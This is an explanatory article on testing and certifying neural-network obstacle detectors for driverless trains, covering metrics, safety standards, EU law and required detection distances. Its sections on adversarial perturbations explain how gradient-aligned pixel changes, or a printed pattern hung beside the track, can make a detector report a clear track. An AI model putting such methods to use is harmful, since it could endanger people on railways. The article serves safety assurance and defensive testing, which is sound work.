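# Neural-network obstacle detection on trains: testing and assuring it against adversarial perturbations

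## How trains detect obstacles with neural networks, and what a perturbation is

An obstacle detector is the set of sensors and software that reports objects on or near the track ahead of a train. On most railways a driver does this job by eye. Driverless trains need a technical system to do it, and engineers now build these systems around neural networks, which are programs that learn from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks can pick out people, vehicles and fallen trees in scenery where hand-written rules fail. A perturbation is any change to a network's input that leaves the correct answer the same or changes it in a known way, such as rain on the lens, a blurred frame or a few altered pixels. A perturbation can cause the network to report a clear track even when a person looking at the same image would still see a child on the rails.

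### Grades of automation

The standard IEC 62267 sorts train operation into grades of automation (GoA) by how many duties staff still perform. Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the standard's list of duties in its guidance, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). One of these duties is preventing collisions, which passes from staff to machine at GoA 3.

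| Grade | Name | Staff aboard | Who prevents collisions with people and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | On-sight operation | Driver | Staff |
| GoA 1 | Non-automated | Driver | Staff |
| GoA 2 | Semi-automated | Driver, supervising | Staff |
| GoA 3 | Driverless | Attendant, no driver | Technical system |
| GoA 4 | Unattended | None | Technical system |

At GoA 2 a computer can already run the train between stations, but a human still looks out of the front window.

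Driverless metros have existed since the 1970s, long before neural networks could recognise pedestrians. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that restricted access and platform doors allow a metro to assume that its track is clear. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025), in *RailGoerl24*, call such lines by their trade nickname, "horizontal lifts", and give the Nuremberg U-Bahn as an example of a system that needs no onboard computer vision. An ordinary railway has level crossings, open platforms and long unfenced stretches, so nobody can assume that its track is clear, and a driver or a detection system has to watch for obstacles.

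### Deployment in late 2026

Closed metros have spread using the older approach. The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), from the international association of public transport (UITP), counted 64 fully automated (GoA 4) lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, totalling 1,026 km. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports on a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, which found that GoA 4 lines had reached 1,686 km by 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length. UITP had expected the total to triple over those five years, so its forecast of more than 3,400 km by 2030 deserves some caution.

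Almost every American mass transit system still requires a driver or operator on board, according to *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026), an Associated Press report of 24 October. Honolulu is the main exception, with an elevated driverless line that opened three years ago. In April, the board of Washington's Metro backed a plan of nearly $1 billion that could take the operator out of the cab on the Red Line in 2033 at the earliest. Los Angeles is reviewing the environmental effects of a new automated subway beneath the Santa Monica Mountains. Both cities would put barriers or doors along the platforms, sealing off the line before automating it, as the older metros did.

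Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told McMurray that a fixed-rail system should be much easier to automate than a vehicle on a road full of obstacles. That seems right for a sealed line, but the comparison is weaker for an open one because a train cannot steer around anything. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) add in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that results from cars do not transfer directly, because trains need to detect obstacles at different distances and match each one to a particular track.

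New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) is planning a more modest test. It wants a company to mount a camera system on the front of a subway car and alert the operator to people or objects on the track, Khalifeh (2026) reported on 13 November in *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people*. The agency plans to spend between $5 million and $10 million on the test, then remove the equipment while it decides on a wider rollout. This is a far easier safety problem than GoA 3 because the operator stays in the cab and may still see someone the system misses.

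Main-line railways have a common European specification for GoA 2 and are still writing the one for GoA 3 and 4. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of GoA 3 and 4 on about 20 km of working branch line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov in Czechia. The line has several unprotected level crossings, and the test vehicle is a converted railcar named EDITA. The team scheduled the runs for early 2026. The paper describes the test scenarios, including one in which an obstacle must trigger a safe stop, but gives no results.

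### From camera to brake

Obstacle detection starts with sensors. A camera captures colour and fine detail but does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance well by timing the return of laser pulses, but few pulses hit a small, distant object. Radar does the same with radio waves, and works better in fog but gives a coarser picture. Most designs combine at least two of these sensors.

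Software then has to find the track, usually by segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as track or not track. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe such a component from safe.trAIn, a publicly funded German research project that set out to build a safety case for a driverless regional train in open surroundings. The component takes a camera image and returns a binary mask that separates the track from everything else.

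A second network detects objects, drawing a box around each one and assigning it a class, such as person or road vehicle, and a confidence score. In *RailSafeNet*, a system for trams (Valach and Gruber, 2025), segmentation and object detection run in parallel and independently. A third stage then applies fixed rules to estimate how far each object is from the rails. These rules use only the outputs of the two networks, so they cannot correct the error if the object network misses a person or the segmentation network draws the track in the wrong place.

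There may be several tracks ahead, so the detector must determine whether each object is on the one the train will take. Laurent (2024), in *Train Ego-Path Detection on Railway Tracks Using End-to-End Deep Learning*, calls this track the ego-path and trained a network to output it directly, as a series of horizontal positions for the left and right rail plus the height in the image at which the path ends. Earlier methods marked every track the train could reach through the switches ahead, which causes false alarms when, for example, a wagon is parked on a reachable track that the train won't take. It is hard to see from a distance which way a switch is set, because this depends on which of its two thin blades lies against the rail, and the blades cover very few pixels.

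Laurent's network matched the true path with an overlap of 97.5% on test images, but this figure covers only scenes in which a human could determine the path. Laurent left 583 of the dataset's 8,500 images unlabeled, either because the camera angle was very unusual or because nobody could say with certainty which track the train would take.

In the last step of the Czech design by Gurnik and colleagues, the perception system sends an alert to an automatic driving module, which brakes the train within the limits set by ETCS, the European signalling and train protection system. ETCS has no function for obstacles, so the engineers added an interface layer between it and the new equipment. The design that Zeller (2025) presented for Siemens in *safe.trAIn* runs detectors with and without AI on data from different sensors. It fuses their results with a digital map and the train's position before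 deciding whether an object counts as an obstacle.

### Three kinds of error

Gleirscher and colleagues define the top hazard of an obstacle detector as the signal "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. The detector can cause this by missing a person on the track, or by drawing an accurate bounding box around the person but assigning it to the neighbouring track. The train keeps its speed in both cases, but a test that scores only the boxes would count the second as a success.

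A false alarm is the more disruptive error. The Office of Rail and Road expects a GoA 4 train that has stopped for a detected obstacle to move again only when an authorised person allows it. That person must first record the suspected cause, its resolution, and that it is safe to continue. With no staff aboard, these steps can take a while. Even a low error rate can cause frequent stops. A camera running at 25 frames per second takes 90,000 pictures an hour, so if one picture in a million wrongly triggered the brakes, the train would stop unnecessarily about every eleven hours.

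Combining frames improves detection. *SynRailObs* (2025), which uses a dataset of artificial railway scenes with obstacles, judged each 15-second clip by a majority vote over its frames and got more than 90% of clips right. A live train could not wait that long, because at 100 km/h it covers over 400 metres in 15 seconds. Designers can also raise the minimum confidence score for reporting an object, which reduces false alarms but leaves more people unreported.

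### The measures

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted area fits the true one. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a distant person fills a box 10 pixels wide and 30 high, a predicted box of the same size but 3 pixels too far to the right shares 210 pixels with the true box. Together they cover 390 pixels, so the IoU is 0.54. With a 4-pixel shift, it drops to 0.43. Many tests count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so for small, distant objects a one-pixel difference can turn a hit into a miss.

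Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, or TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of objects found and FN is the number missed. If 200 people appear in the test images and the detector finds 188, recall is 0.94. Recall is the image measure most directly related to safety, and Zeller treats 1 − recall as the probability that the detector fails when it is needed.

Mean average precision (mAP) also accounts for false detections. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. To calculate average precision (AP) for one class, evaluators sort all reports of that class from highest to lowest confidence, go down the list, and record precision each time recall rises. AP is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose the images contain two people and the detector makes three reports which, sorted by confidence, are correct, false and correct. Precision is 1 when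 the first person is detected and 2/3 when the second is detected. Each person accounts for half the recall, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. If the class "road vehicle" has an AP of 0.50, the mAP over both classes is 0.67.

On the railway benchmark of Bätz and colleagues, the best network reached an AP of 71.2 out of 100 for people and 45.5 for road vehicles, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AP falls when a detector misses people, but also when false detections rank above correct ones, so a score of 71.2 does not mean that the network missed 29% of the people. A detector can therefore raise its mAP without finding one more person, which makes mAP alone a poor basis for a safety claim.

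Safety engineers instead use a safety integrity level (SIL) to grade how dependable a safety function must be. The railway standard EN 50129 links each level to a tolerable hazard rate, the number of dangerous failures allowed per hour of operation.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Continuous running per dangerous failure, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 years |
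| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |

Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for obstacle detection on low-speed freight trains, which they associate with SIL 3. Comparing a detector's recall with this limit requires knowing how often the train meets obstacles, because recall is the share of objects detected and the limit is a rate over time. For example, if a train meets an obstacle every 10,000 hours and the detector misses one in a hundred, dangerous misses occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the limit.

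### Why a tiny change can flip the answer

The simplest possible detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds everything up:

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

It reports an obstacle when the score $s$ is above zero. Now let somebody who knows the weights change every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Every one of these changes pushes the score down, and the total drop is

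$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

A greyscale full-HD image has 1920 × 1080 = 2,073,600 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, $\varepsilon$ is one step, and every weight has a size of 0.001, the score drops by 2,073,600 × 0.001 / 255, or about 8.1. An image that scored +4 now scores −4.1, so the detector misses the obstacle, although no human could see the difference between the two images.

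Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because some pixels raise it and others lower it, and most of the effect cancels. The typical shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 1,440 here, so the shift is about 0.006. The aligned change shifts the score 1,440 times as much, although both alter every pixel by exactly one step. A detector can therefore pass any number of random-noise tests and still be vulnerable to aligned changes.

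Real networks are not linear, but many consist largely of linear pieces. Close to any given image, they behave roughly like the sum above, with the gradient (the slope of the score with respect to each pixel) in place of the weights. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2014. Computing the gradient is routine, since training a network uses the same calculation. The linear approximation does not give the size of change that would fool a particular railway detector, which has to be found by experiment.

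### Random, natural and adversarial perturbations

A random perturbation, such as artificial noise added to each pixel, is drawn at random, independently of the network. A natural perturbation is the kind of change that occurs in service, such as rain, fog, blur, sensor noise or low light, and it can be severe even without an attacker. Networks trained on *SynRailObs* reached an mAP between 0.497 and 0.637 in normal and rainy scenes but fell below 0.5 in fog and darkness, a level the researchers call unacceptable for safety-critical use.

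An adversarial perturbation is one found by searching for changes that make the network err. An attacker may run this search, but testers also run it to learn how badly the network can fail, and they have done so on railway images. Natural perturbations can also be adversarial, as when a tester tries a thousand combinations of fog density and sun angle and keeps the one that causes the worst errors.

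Robustness is the degree to which a network's output stays correct under a stated set of perturbations. The most common formal version uses a norm, which is a way of measuring the distance between two images. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ an image and $y$ the correct output. The network is robust at $x$ within radius $\varepsilon$ if

$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

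The set of all such images $x'$ is the norm ball around $x$. With $p = \infty$, the distance is the largest change to any pixel, so the ball contains every image in which no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p = 2$, the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, which permits a large change in a few pixels or a small one in many. An object detector returns boxes rather than a single label, so a tester has to replace "equals $y$" with something like "still reports every person, with an IoU of at least 0.5".

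This definition is exact, but it applies to only one image at a time, so robustness on one picture of a level crossing does not imply robustness on the next. The ball also excludes most of the image changes that weather and vibration cause. If the camera moves enough to shift the image by two pixels, a person sees the same scene, but every pixel along a sharp edge may change from dark to bright, which puts the new image far outside any small ball.

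### The trouble for software testing

Nobody can test a program on every input, so testers divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, try a few from each group, and assume the program handles the rest correctly. The German project KI-LOK ran from 2021 to 2024 to develop test methods for AI components in railways. Its partners, listed in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *AI locomotive systems*, were that institute, ITPower Solutions, neurocat, Thales Deutschland and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, and the federal economics ministry funded the project. ITPower's project report, *KI-LOK*, describes a paradigm shift in software testing, in which the assumption that similar inputs always lead to similar outputs no longer holds.

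The report calls this "non-deterministic", which is misleading, because a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image. However, its output can change abruptly between nearly identical images. Ordinary software can change abruptly too. A program that brakes for anything closer than 500 metres behaves differently at 499 and 501, but the specification states the threshold, so a tester knows to try both sides of it. Nobody wrote down the boundaries where a neural network's output changes, and they run through a space with millions of dimensions.

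Testing every possible small change to an image is infeasible. If each pixel of a full-HD greyscale image can become one step darker, become one step brighter or stay the same, the number of possible images has about 989,000 digits. The *KI-LOK* researchers accepted that there will always be some probability of failure after a minimal change. They still divided inputs into groups, but assigned each group a probability from a statistical model of the conditions in which the train will run.

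## Which safety standards and laws apply

Many railway safety documents apply to an obstacle detector on a European main line. They set out how safe the system must be and how engineers should develop its software, but they rely on a written specification of what the software should do. A neural network has no such specification, which soon causes problems for assessors.

### The safety process

*Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković et al., 2022) derives the safety target for an obstacle detector from European law. Directive 2016/797, the EU law under which authorities approve rail vehicles and equipment, requires a level of safety that matches the goals for the network. The basic goal across the EU is to keep at least the existing level, so a detector that replaces a driver must be at least as safe as the driver. Replacing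 the driver is also a significant change to the railway, so the company must follow the common safety method, an EU procedure for assessing the risk of such changes.

These rules apply regardless of how the detector works. The gap is in the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), which turn the directive into detailed requirements. In 2022, Rosić and colleagues found nothing about obstacle detectors in the TSI for signalling and train control. The TSI for operations covered obstacles only in general terms and mostly referred to national and company rules, which vary. For example, British drivers must report leaves on the track, but drivers in many other countries need not. The researchers also found no defined method for determining the existing level of safety, on which the whole target depends.

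EN 50126 sets out the engineering process for a railway system, from concept through hazard analysis, safety requirements, design, validation and operation to decommissioning. An assessor can apply it to a system containing a neural network because it covers the hazards of the whole system and does not prescribe a technology. Its companion EN 50129, the source of the SIL table, adds the safety case for electronic equipment. Neither standard gives a method for deriving a SIL from a network's test scores. Zeller told a conference in April 2025 that no standard contained a generally accepted method for this, and that the rail sector had no safety standard for AI-based perception.

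IEC 62267, the source of the automation grades, covers driverless trains, but only for urban transit on an exclusive guideway, meaning track that cars and pedestrians do not share. For a branch line with level crossings, an assessor can use the standard's list of the driver's duties but cannot assume, as the standard does, that cars and pedestrians are kept off the track.

### The software standard

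EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), is the railway standard most directly relevant to neural networks. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, wrote it to replace two older software standards. Machine learning appears in two of its annexes, one binding and one for guidance.

The binding annex rates development techniques from "mandatory" down to "not recommended", and CENELEC gives artificial intelligence and machine learning the lowest rating at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer may still use a neural network, but must write down the reasons in the project's quality assurance plan or a document it refers to. If the developer uses one of the approved combinations of techniques, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that the developer applied them correctly. For any other combination, the assessor "may" accept the developer's justification, so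 approval of a neural network depends much more on one assessor's judgement.

Other parts of the binding annex also fit neural networks badly. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, every approved combination of techniques for testing a component includes measuring how much of the code the tests have run. A network's code performs largely the same multiplications on every image, so a test with a single picture of an empty track can run nearly all of it. Coverage close to 100% is therefore no evidence that the network can find a person. From SIL 1 upwards, CENELEC also highly recommends testing by groups of inputs, but the KI-LOK researchers found that this method's main assumption fails for neural networks.

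The guidance annex separates the program from what it has learned. The code that defines the network, the training algorithm and the software that runs the finished network are ordinary programs, and the normal rules apply to them. For the learned behaviour, CENELEC lists four problems that it is not confident any current or emerging technique can solve:

- The training data may leave out situations that occur in service.
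- Testers cannot know how much of the trained network's behaviour their tests have covered.
- It is hard to check that the network has learned the intended function, because it only approximates that function statistically.
- Adversarial attacks can make a small change to a picture that completely changes how the network classifies an object.

The annex gives a tester no size of change to try and no pass mark.

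CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (CENELEC, 2026), in April 2026 and took comments until 26 June. It adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. Part of it covers the use of AI tools to develop software, rather than neural networks that run on trains. BSI, the British standards body, lists examples of AI in non-safety-critical areas among the planned additions. The catalogue entry *Railway Applications* (iTeh Standards, 2026) gives April 2027 as the publication date. Under these plans, machine learning in an obstacle detector with a SIL will still be "not recommended" after the amendment.

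### What existing standards can certify

*Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Jan Peleska, Anne Haxthausen and Thierry Lecomte, 2022) examines which technologies in an unattended train on an open railway could be certified under the railway standards of the time. Conventional control functions could be certified, because engineers can specify them fully and check the program against the specification. Functions that use AI to perceive the surroundings, such as obstacle detection, needed new or extended standards.

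For these functions, the researchers used ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case covering a long list of topics but does not prescribe particular techniques. As a thought experiment, they designed a train controller, evaluated it against the standard, and concluded that freight and metro trains with this design could be certifiable. Treating these functions separately lets a project assess most of the train through the ordinary process and focus the safety argument on perception. The conclusion about certification is less well supported, because the researchers evaluated their own hypothetical design, and following UL 4600 does not by itself satisfy European railway law.

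Carmakers have a more directly relevant document in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024. It covers safety requirements for an AI component, the management of its training and test data, and the argument that the component is safe enough. It builds on two earlier car standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation. A network that misses a person in fog falls under ISO 21448, since its code and hardware may be working as designed. Railway assessors can borrow this distinction and the way of organising the evidence, but they must set new detection distances and failure rates for trains. They can also consult ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a more general technical report on functional safety and AI systems,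 although they can't certify a system against it.

### How the EU AI Act reaches trains

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Article 15 does not yet create a legal duty to test obstacle detectors on trains against adversarial perturbations.

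The reason is that Annex I lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the Act applies alongside the product law. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems and includes Directive 2016/797. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the rule for Section B in July, and only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to those products. The table follows the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

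| Provision | Subject | Effect on a main-line obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Which product components count as high-risk | Applies directly from 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 8–15 | Technical requirements, including adversarial examples | No direct effect; the Commission must take them into account in new railway rules |
| Articles 16–27 | Duties of developers and users of high-risk systems | No direct effect |
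| Articles 57–59 | Supervised trial schemes ("sandboxes") | Apply only once railway law includes the Act's requirements |
| Article 60a | Testing in real-world conditions | Member states may allow it under a national framework |
| Article 106 | Amends Directive 2016/797 | In application since 27 July 2026 |

Article 106 links the Act to railway law by requiring the European Commission to take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into account whenever it adopts rules on AI safety components under the directive. This duty falls on the Commission, so the detector's manufacturer will have to meet something like Article 15 only after the Commission has written it into a TSI. The Commission can decide how much to include, because it only has to take the requirements "into account".

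There is no deadline for adding matching requirements to the sector laws either; the European Parliament and Council expect this to happen "in due course". For machinery, by contrast, which the same amendment moved from Section A to Section B, the Commission must adopt AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. A railway detector can therefore be classified as high-risk from that date without any of the duties that normally come with that classification.

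An obstacle detector that brakes the train clearly fits the Act's definition of a safety component, which now covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The definition also seems to cover a camera that only warns the driver, since the warning is meant to prevent a collision. The second condition in Article 6(1) is that an independent body must assess the product. The Act's other route to high-risk status is a list of uses in Annex III. The list includes safety components in road traffic management, but Osborne Clarke's text shows no entry for railways. Directive 2016/797 does not cover metros and trams, so a tram detector such as RailSafeNet appears to fall outside even the indirect route.

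Article 60a may bring Article 15 into railway practice before a new TSI does. The amendment lets member states allow real-world tests of Section B systems to check them against Articles 8 to 15. A state that does so must first adopt a framework with detailed rules and notify the Commission. Such a framework could call for adversarial tests in a trial like the Czech one, years before any railway rule requires them.

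### Attacks through the camera's view

CENELEC's technical specification for railway cybersecurity, CLC/TS 50701, adapts IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Engineers divide the system into zones of equipment with similar security needs and identify the conduits through which data pass between them. They then choose protections against the threats to each zone and conduit. The International Electrotechnical Commission has developed IEC 63452 to turn this approach into an international standard.

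This works well against an attacker who gets into the train's network and alters the image on its way from the camera to the computer. Authentication, encryption and integrity checks all help. An attacker would normally need access to the network to change every pixel by one brightness step, as in the linear example, because someone beside the track can't set two million pixels individually.

Without sending any data or touching any equipment, an attacker could hang a printed sheet beside the line with a pattern that a search has found to make the network miss people near the sheet. The train's own camera would send a true picture of the scene over a secure cable to unmodified software, and the detector would report a clear track. IEC 62443 requires systems to validate their inputs, but an ordinary validity check would pass this image because its format is correct and its content is genuine.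 An assessor could try to interpret the requirement more broadly to cover the sheet.

The method still allows a security analyst to treat the camera's view as another conduit and list the sheet as a threat. But the usual protections for a conduit do not help, and the people who know how to test for the weakness are those who train the network.

The safety team's targets are rates of dangerous failure per hour, which suit failures that occur fairly regularly. An attacker chooses the time and place and can repeat whatever works, so past failures don't give a reliable rate. Safety engineers therefore have a reason to treat the sheet as the security team's responsibility, but the security team may find no compromised device and return the problem as a weakness of the neural network.

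The documents differ on whether adversarial attacks are a safety or a cybersecurity problem. CENELEC lists them among the problems of developing safe software, which makes them a matter for the safety team. The AI Act treats them as cybersecurity and covers errors caused by the surroundings in a separate paragraph of Article 15. This division is awkward for testers because searching for the fog conditions that most impair detection is a form of adversarial testing, even though no attacker is involved.

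Under the 2026 amendment, a product that falls fully under the Act and meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, including those on adversarial inputs. According to the European Parliament and Council, this holds only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The rule does not apply to trains today. If a future TSI adopts it, an assessor should check whether the declaration rests on tests of what the camera captures or only on tests of the network that processes the images.

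Until then, it is up to each project to assign the work. A project can list the printed sheet in both the safety team's hazard log and the security team's threat list, and make one named person responsible for testing it.

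## Deriving the required detection distance and error rate

Under European law, an obstacle detector should be at least as safe as the driver it replaces, but that standard is too general to test directly. A tester needs to know how far ahead the detector must report a person, how many people it may report too late, and how often it may stop the train unnecessarily. Deriving these numbers starts with a list of hazardous events.

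### The hazardous events

Rosić and colleagues sort obstacles by whether they can move, where they are, and whether hitting them endangers the train. The table condenses their list.

| Obstacle | What a driver does | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging or thin branches on the track | Nothing | None |
| Thick branches, leaves or deeper water on the track | Slows down and reports it | Damage and delay |
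| Rail vehicle, landslide or building material on the track | Stops, with emergency braking if necessary | Catastrophe aboard the train |
| Person, small animal or light vehicle on the track | Sounds the horn; stops if they cannot get clear | Death outside the train |
| Large animal or heavy vehicle on the track | Sounds the horn, slows down, may brake hard | Serious harm aboard and outside |
| Person, animal or vehicle beside the track | Sounds the horn; brakes if they move towards the track | As above, if they enter the track |
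| Damaged structures or unstable ground beside the track | Reports it to the control centre | Indirect, but can be serious |

*D5.2* (2025), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, adds events such as fire and broken rails. The partnership's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) analyses the hazards of an automated train, but it covers failures of three modules other than perception, which it leaves to a separate work package.

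For each row, an engineer asks how the detector could cause the outcome. It might miss the object, report it too late, place it on the wrong track or mistake it for something harmless. The detector also errs if it makes the train brake hard for harmless packaging.

Kageyama (2024), in *Obstacle Detection using Camera and LiDAR for Train Forward Surveillance*, analysed 8,343 Japanese collisions and related incidents over 20 years. People accounted for 57%, cars and motorcycles for 42%, and rocks, trees and avalanches together for 0.3%. A thousand test scenes in these proportions would include only about three with rocks, trees or avalanches, far too few to test the hazard that could derail the train.

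### The distance at which detection still helps

A train that brakes steadily at $a$ from speed $v$ stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed over that time is $v/2$, so it covers

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A train braking at 0.7 m/s² from 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) takes about 1,410 m to stop. Each second between the obstacle coming into view and the brakes starting to slow the train adds another 44 m.

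The same formula gives the highest speed from which a train can stop within a given detection range, $v = \sqrt{2ad}$. With a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² and no delay, a range of 300 m allows about 88 km/h. If a curve cuts the range to 70 m, the limit falls to about 43 km/h. A delay of two seconds lowers these speeds to 81 and 36 km/h.

Later detection can still reduce the harm. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, considers a train approaching a stranded car at 130 km/h and braking at 1 m/s². The train needs 652 m to stop, but the car's driver can hear the horn from about 350 m away. If the train starts braking there, the car's driver has about 11 seconds to get out.

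If the detector reports the car at half the stopping distance, the train brakes but still hits it at 92 km/h. Tagiew cites a German standard that assumes a crash above 40 km/h kills the car's driver. Slowing the train to that speed before impact requires detection at 590 m, only 62 m less than a full stop requires. For a person on the track, the standard assumes death at any speed, so the train has to stop before reaching them unless they move away.

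Published detection ranges are mostly shorter than this. In the summer of 2025, a retrofitted Dutch train made 49 automated runs between Hengelo and Enschede with a safety driver aboard. The line speed is 125 km/h, from which a train braking at 1 m/s² needs about 600 m to stop. According to Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), the system detected people at about 50–70 m in static daytime tests. Kageyama used a camera and nine lidars on a stationary truck and detected a person more than 90% of the time at up to 400 m. When detection succeeds, that distance is enough to stop from 102 km/h.

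CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains* reports that the EU project SMART2 achieved a detection distance of over 2 km by combining three subsystems. SMART2 uses both onboard and trackside equipment, and a trackside sensor can cover track that a curve hides from the train.

### How few pixels a distant person fills

The height of a person in the image is

$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

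where $H$ is the person's real height, $d$ the distance and $f$ the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.7 m person at 300 m is about 11 pixels tall. The table assumes this camera, a person 0.4 m wide and no braking delay.

| Distance | Top speed at 1.0 m/s² | Top speed at 0.7 m/s² | Height in pixels | Width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 43 km/h | 36 km/h | 49 | 11 |
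| 300 m | 88 km/h | 74 km/h | 11 | 2.7 |
| 652 m | 130 km/h | 109 km/h | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 m | 161 km/h | 135 km/h | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,410 m | 191 km/h | 160 km/h | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Small targets leave less margin against perturbation. The person covers about 555 pixels at 70 m but only 30 at 300 m. In the linear detector described earlier, those 30 pixels alone must raise the score above zero, while an adversarial perturbation can lower it by changing pixels anywhere in the surrounding image.

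Blur also does more damage at a distance. If vibration smears the image sideways over five pixels, the person at 300 m, who is 2.7 pixels wide, mixes with the background and keeps only about half the original contrast, while the person at 70 m is 11 pixels wide and keeps full contrast in the middle. A box 2.7 pixels wide also fails the usual IoU test if it is one pixel off to the side. Testing has to establish how much recall a particular network loses, but tests on nearby people will probably understate the loss.

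A longer lens helps on straight track. Raising the focal length from 2,000 to about 6,700 pixels makes the person 11 pixels tall at 1,000 m, but narrows the view of a 1,920-pixel-wide image from 51 to 16 degrees. On a curve with a radius of 2,000 m, the track leaves the narrower view after about 570 m.

A draft Indian requirement shows how sensor limits can shape a safety rule. *Railway Safety Audio Alert System* (2026), from the Indian railways' information systems centre (CRIS), specifies a camera system that warns the driver. The system must detect a 1.7 m person at 1,000 m on straight track in normal visibility. The required range shrinks in proportion to height, so the system need only warn of a 1 m tall child at 588 m. This keeps the person's height in pixels constant, which suits the camera, but the train needs just as much distance to stop for a child. The system must also work at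 up to 160 km/h. To stop within 1,000 m from that speed, the train must brake at no less than 0.99 m/s² and the driver must react instantly.

### Tolerable misses and false alarms

Tagiew proposes a measure that combines distance with error rate. As the train approaches, the tester records the distance at which the detector has found a chosen share of obstacles, say 95%, and compares it with the number of false alarms per hour. IoU does not reflect whether a box is wrong in a dangerous direction, and mAP scores single images instead of a whole approach. At 130 km/h, first reporting a person at 700 m is early enough, even if the detector missed the person in every earlier frame, but 300 m is too late.

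To set the share, let $T$ be the tolerable rate of fatal accidents per hour and $\lambda$ the number of times per hour that an obstacle is in view early enough for the train to stop. If every late report causes a death, the permitted probability of a late report is

$$p \le \frac{T}{\lambda}$$

The European design targets that Tagiew cites are 10⁻⁷ per hour for an accident with one death and 10⁻⁹ per hour for one with several. If a train meets a person on the track once every 5,000 hours, the detector may be late in one of every 2,000 encounters. If a landslide that could kill several passengers appears once in a million hours, the detector may be late in one of every 1,000 such events. The stricter accident target leads to a looser detector requirement in this example because the landslide is much rarer.

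False alarms have a separate limit. Tagiew adopts a maximum of 10⁻⁴ unnecessary emergency brakings per hour, or one in 10,000 hours, from an earlier German project, KOMPAS. He suggests a limit of 10⁻² per hour for unnecessary use of the horn, because sounding it does not block the line. CRIS allows three false positives per 100 km. At 100 km/h that is three an hour, 30,000 times the KOMPAS limit, which is tolerable only because a driver hears the warning and decides what to do. CRIS also requires zero false negatives, which no finite trial can prove.

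### The driver as a yardstick

The EU's common safety method allows a new system to be compared with one already in use, as an alternative to calculating the risk. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver can serve as the reference system, because the regulation requires only similar functions and interfaces, used in similar conditions. Making this comparison requires measuring how well drivers perform.

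*Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 43 professional drivers in two simulators, 18 in Berlin and 25 in Braunschweig. Cubes in bright orange or a duller orange-brown, with sides of 90 or 180 cm, appeared about 800 m ahead on or beside straight track. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn as soon as they saw a cube. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 690 reactions.

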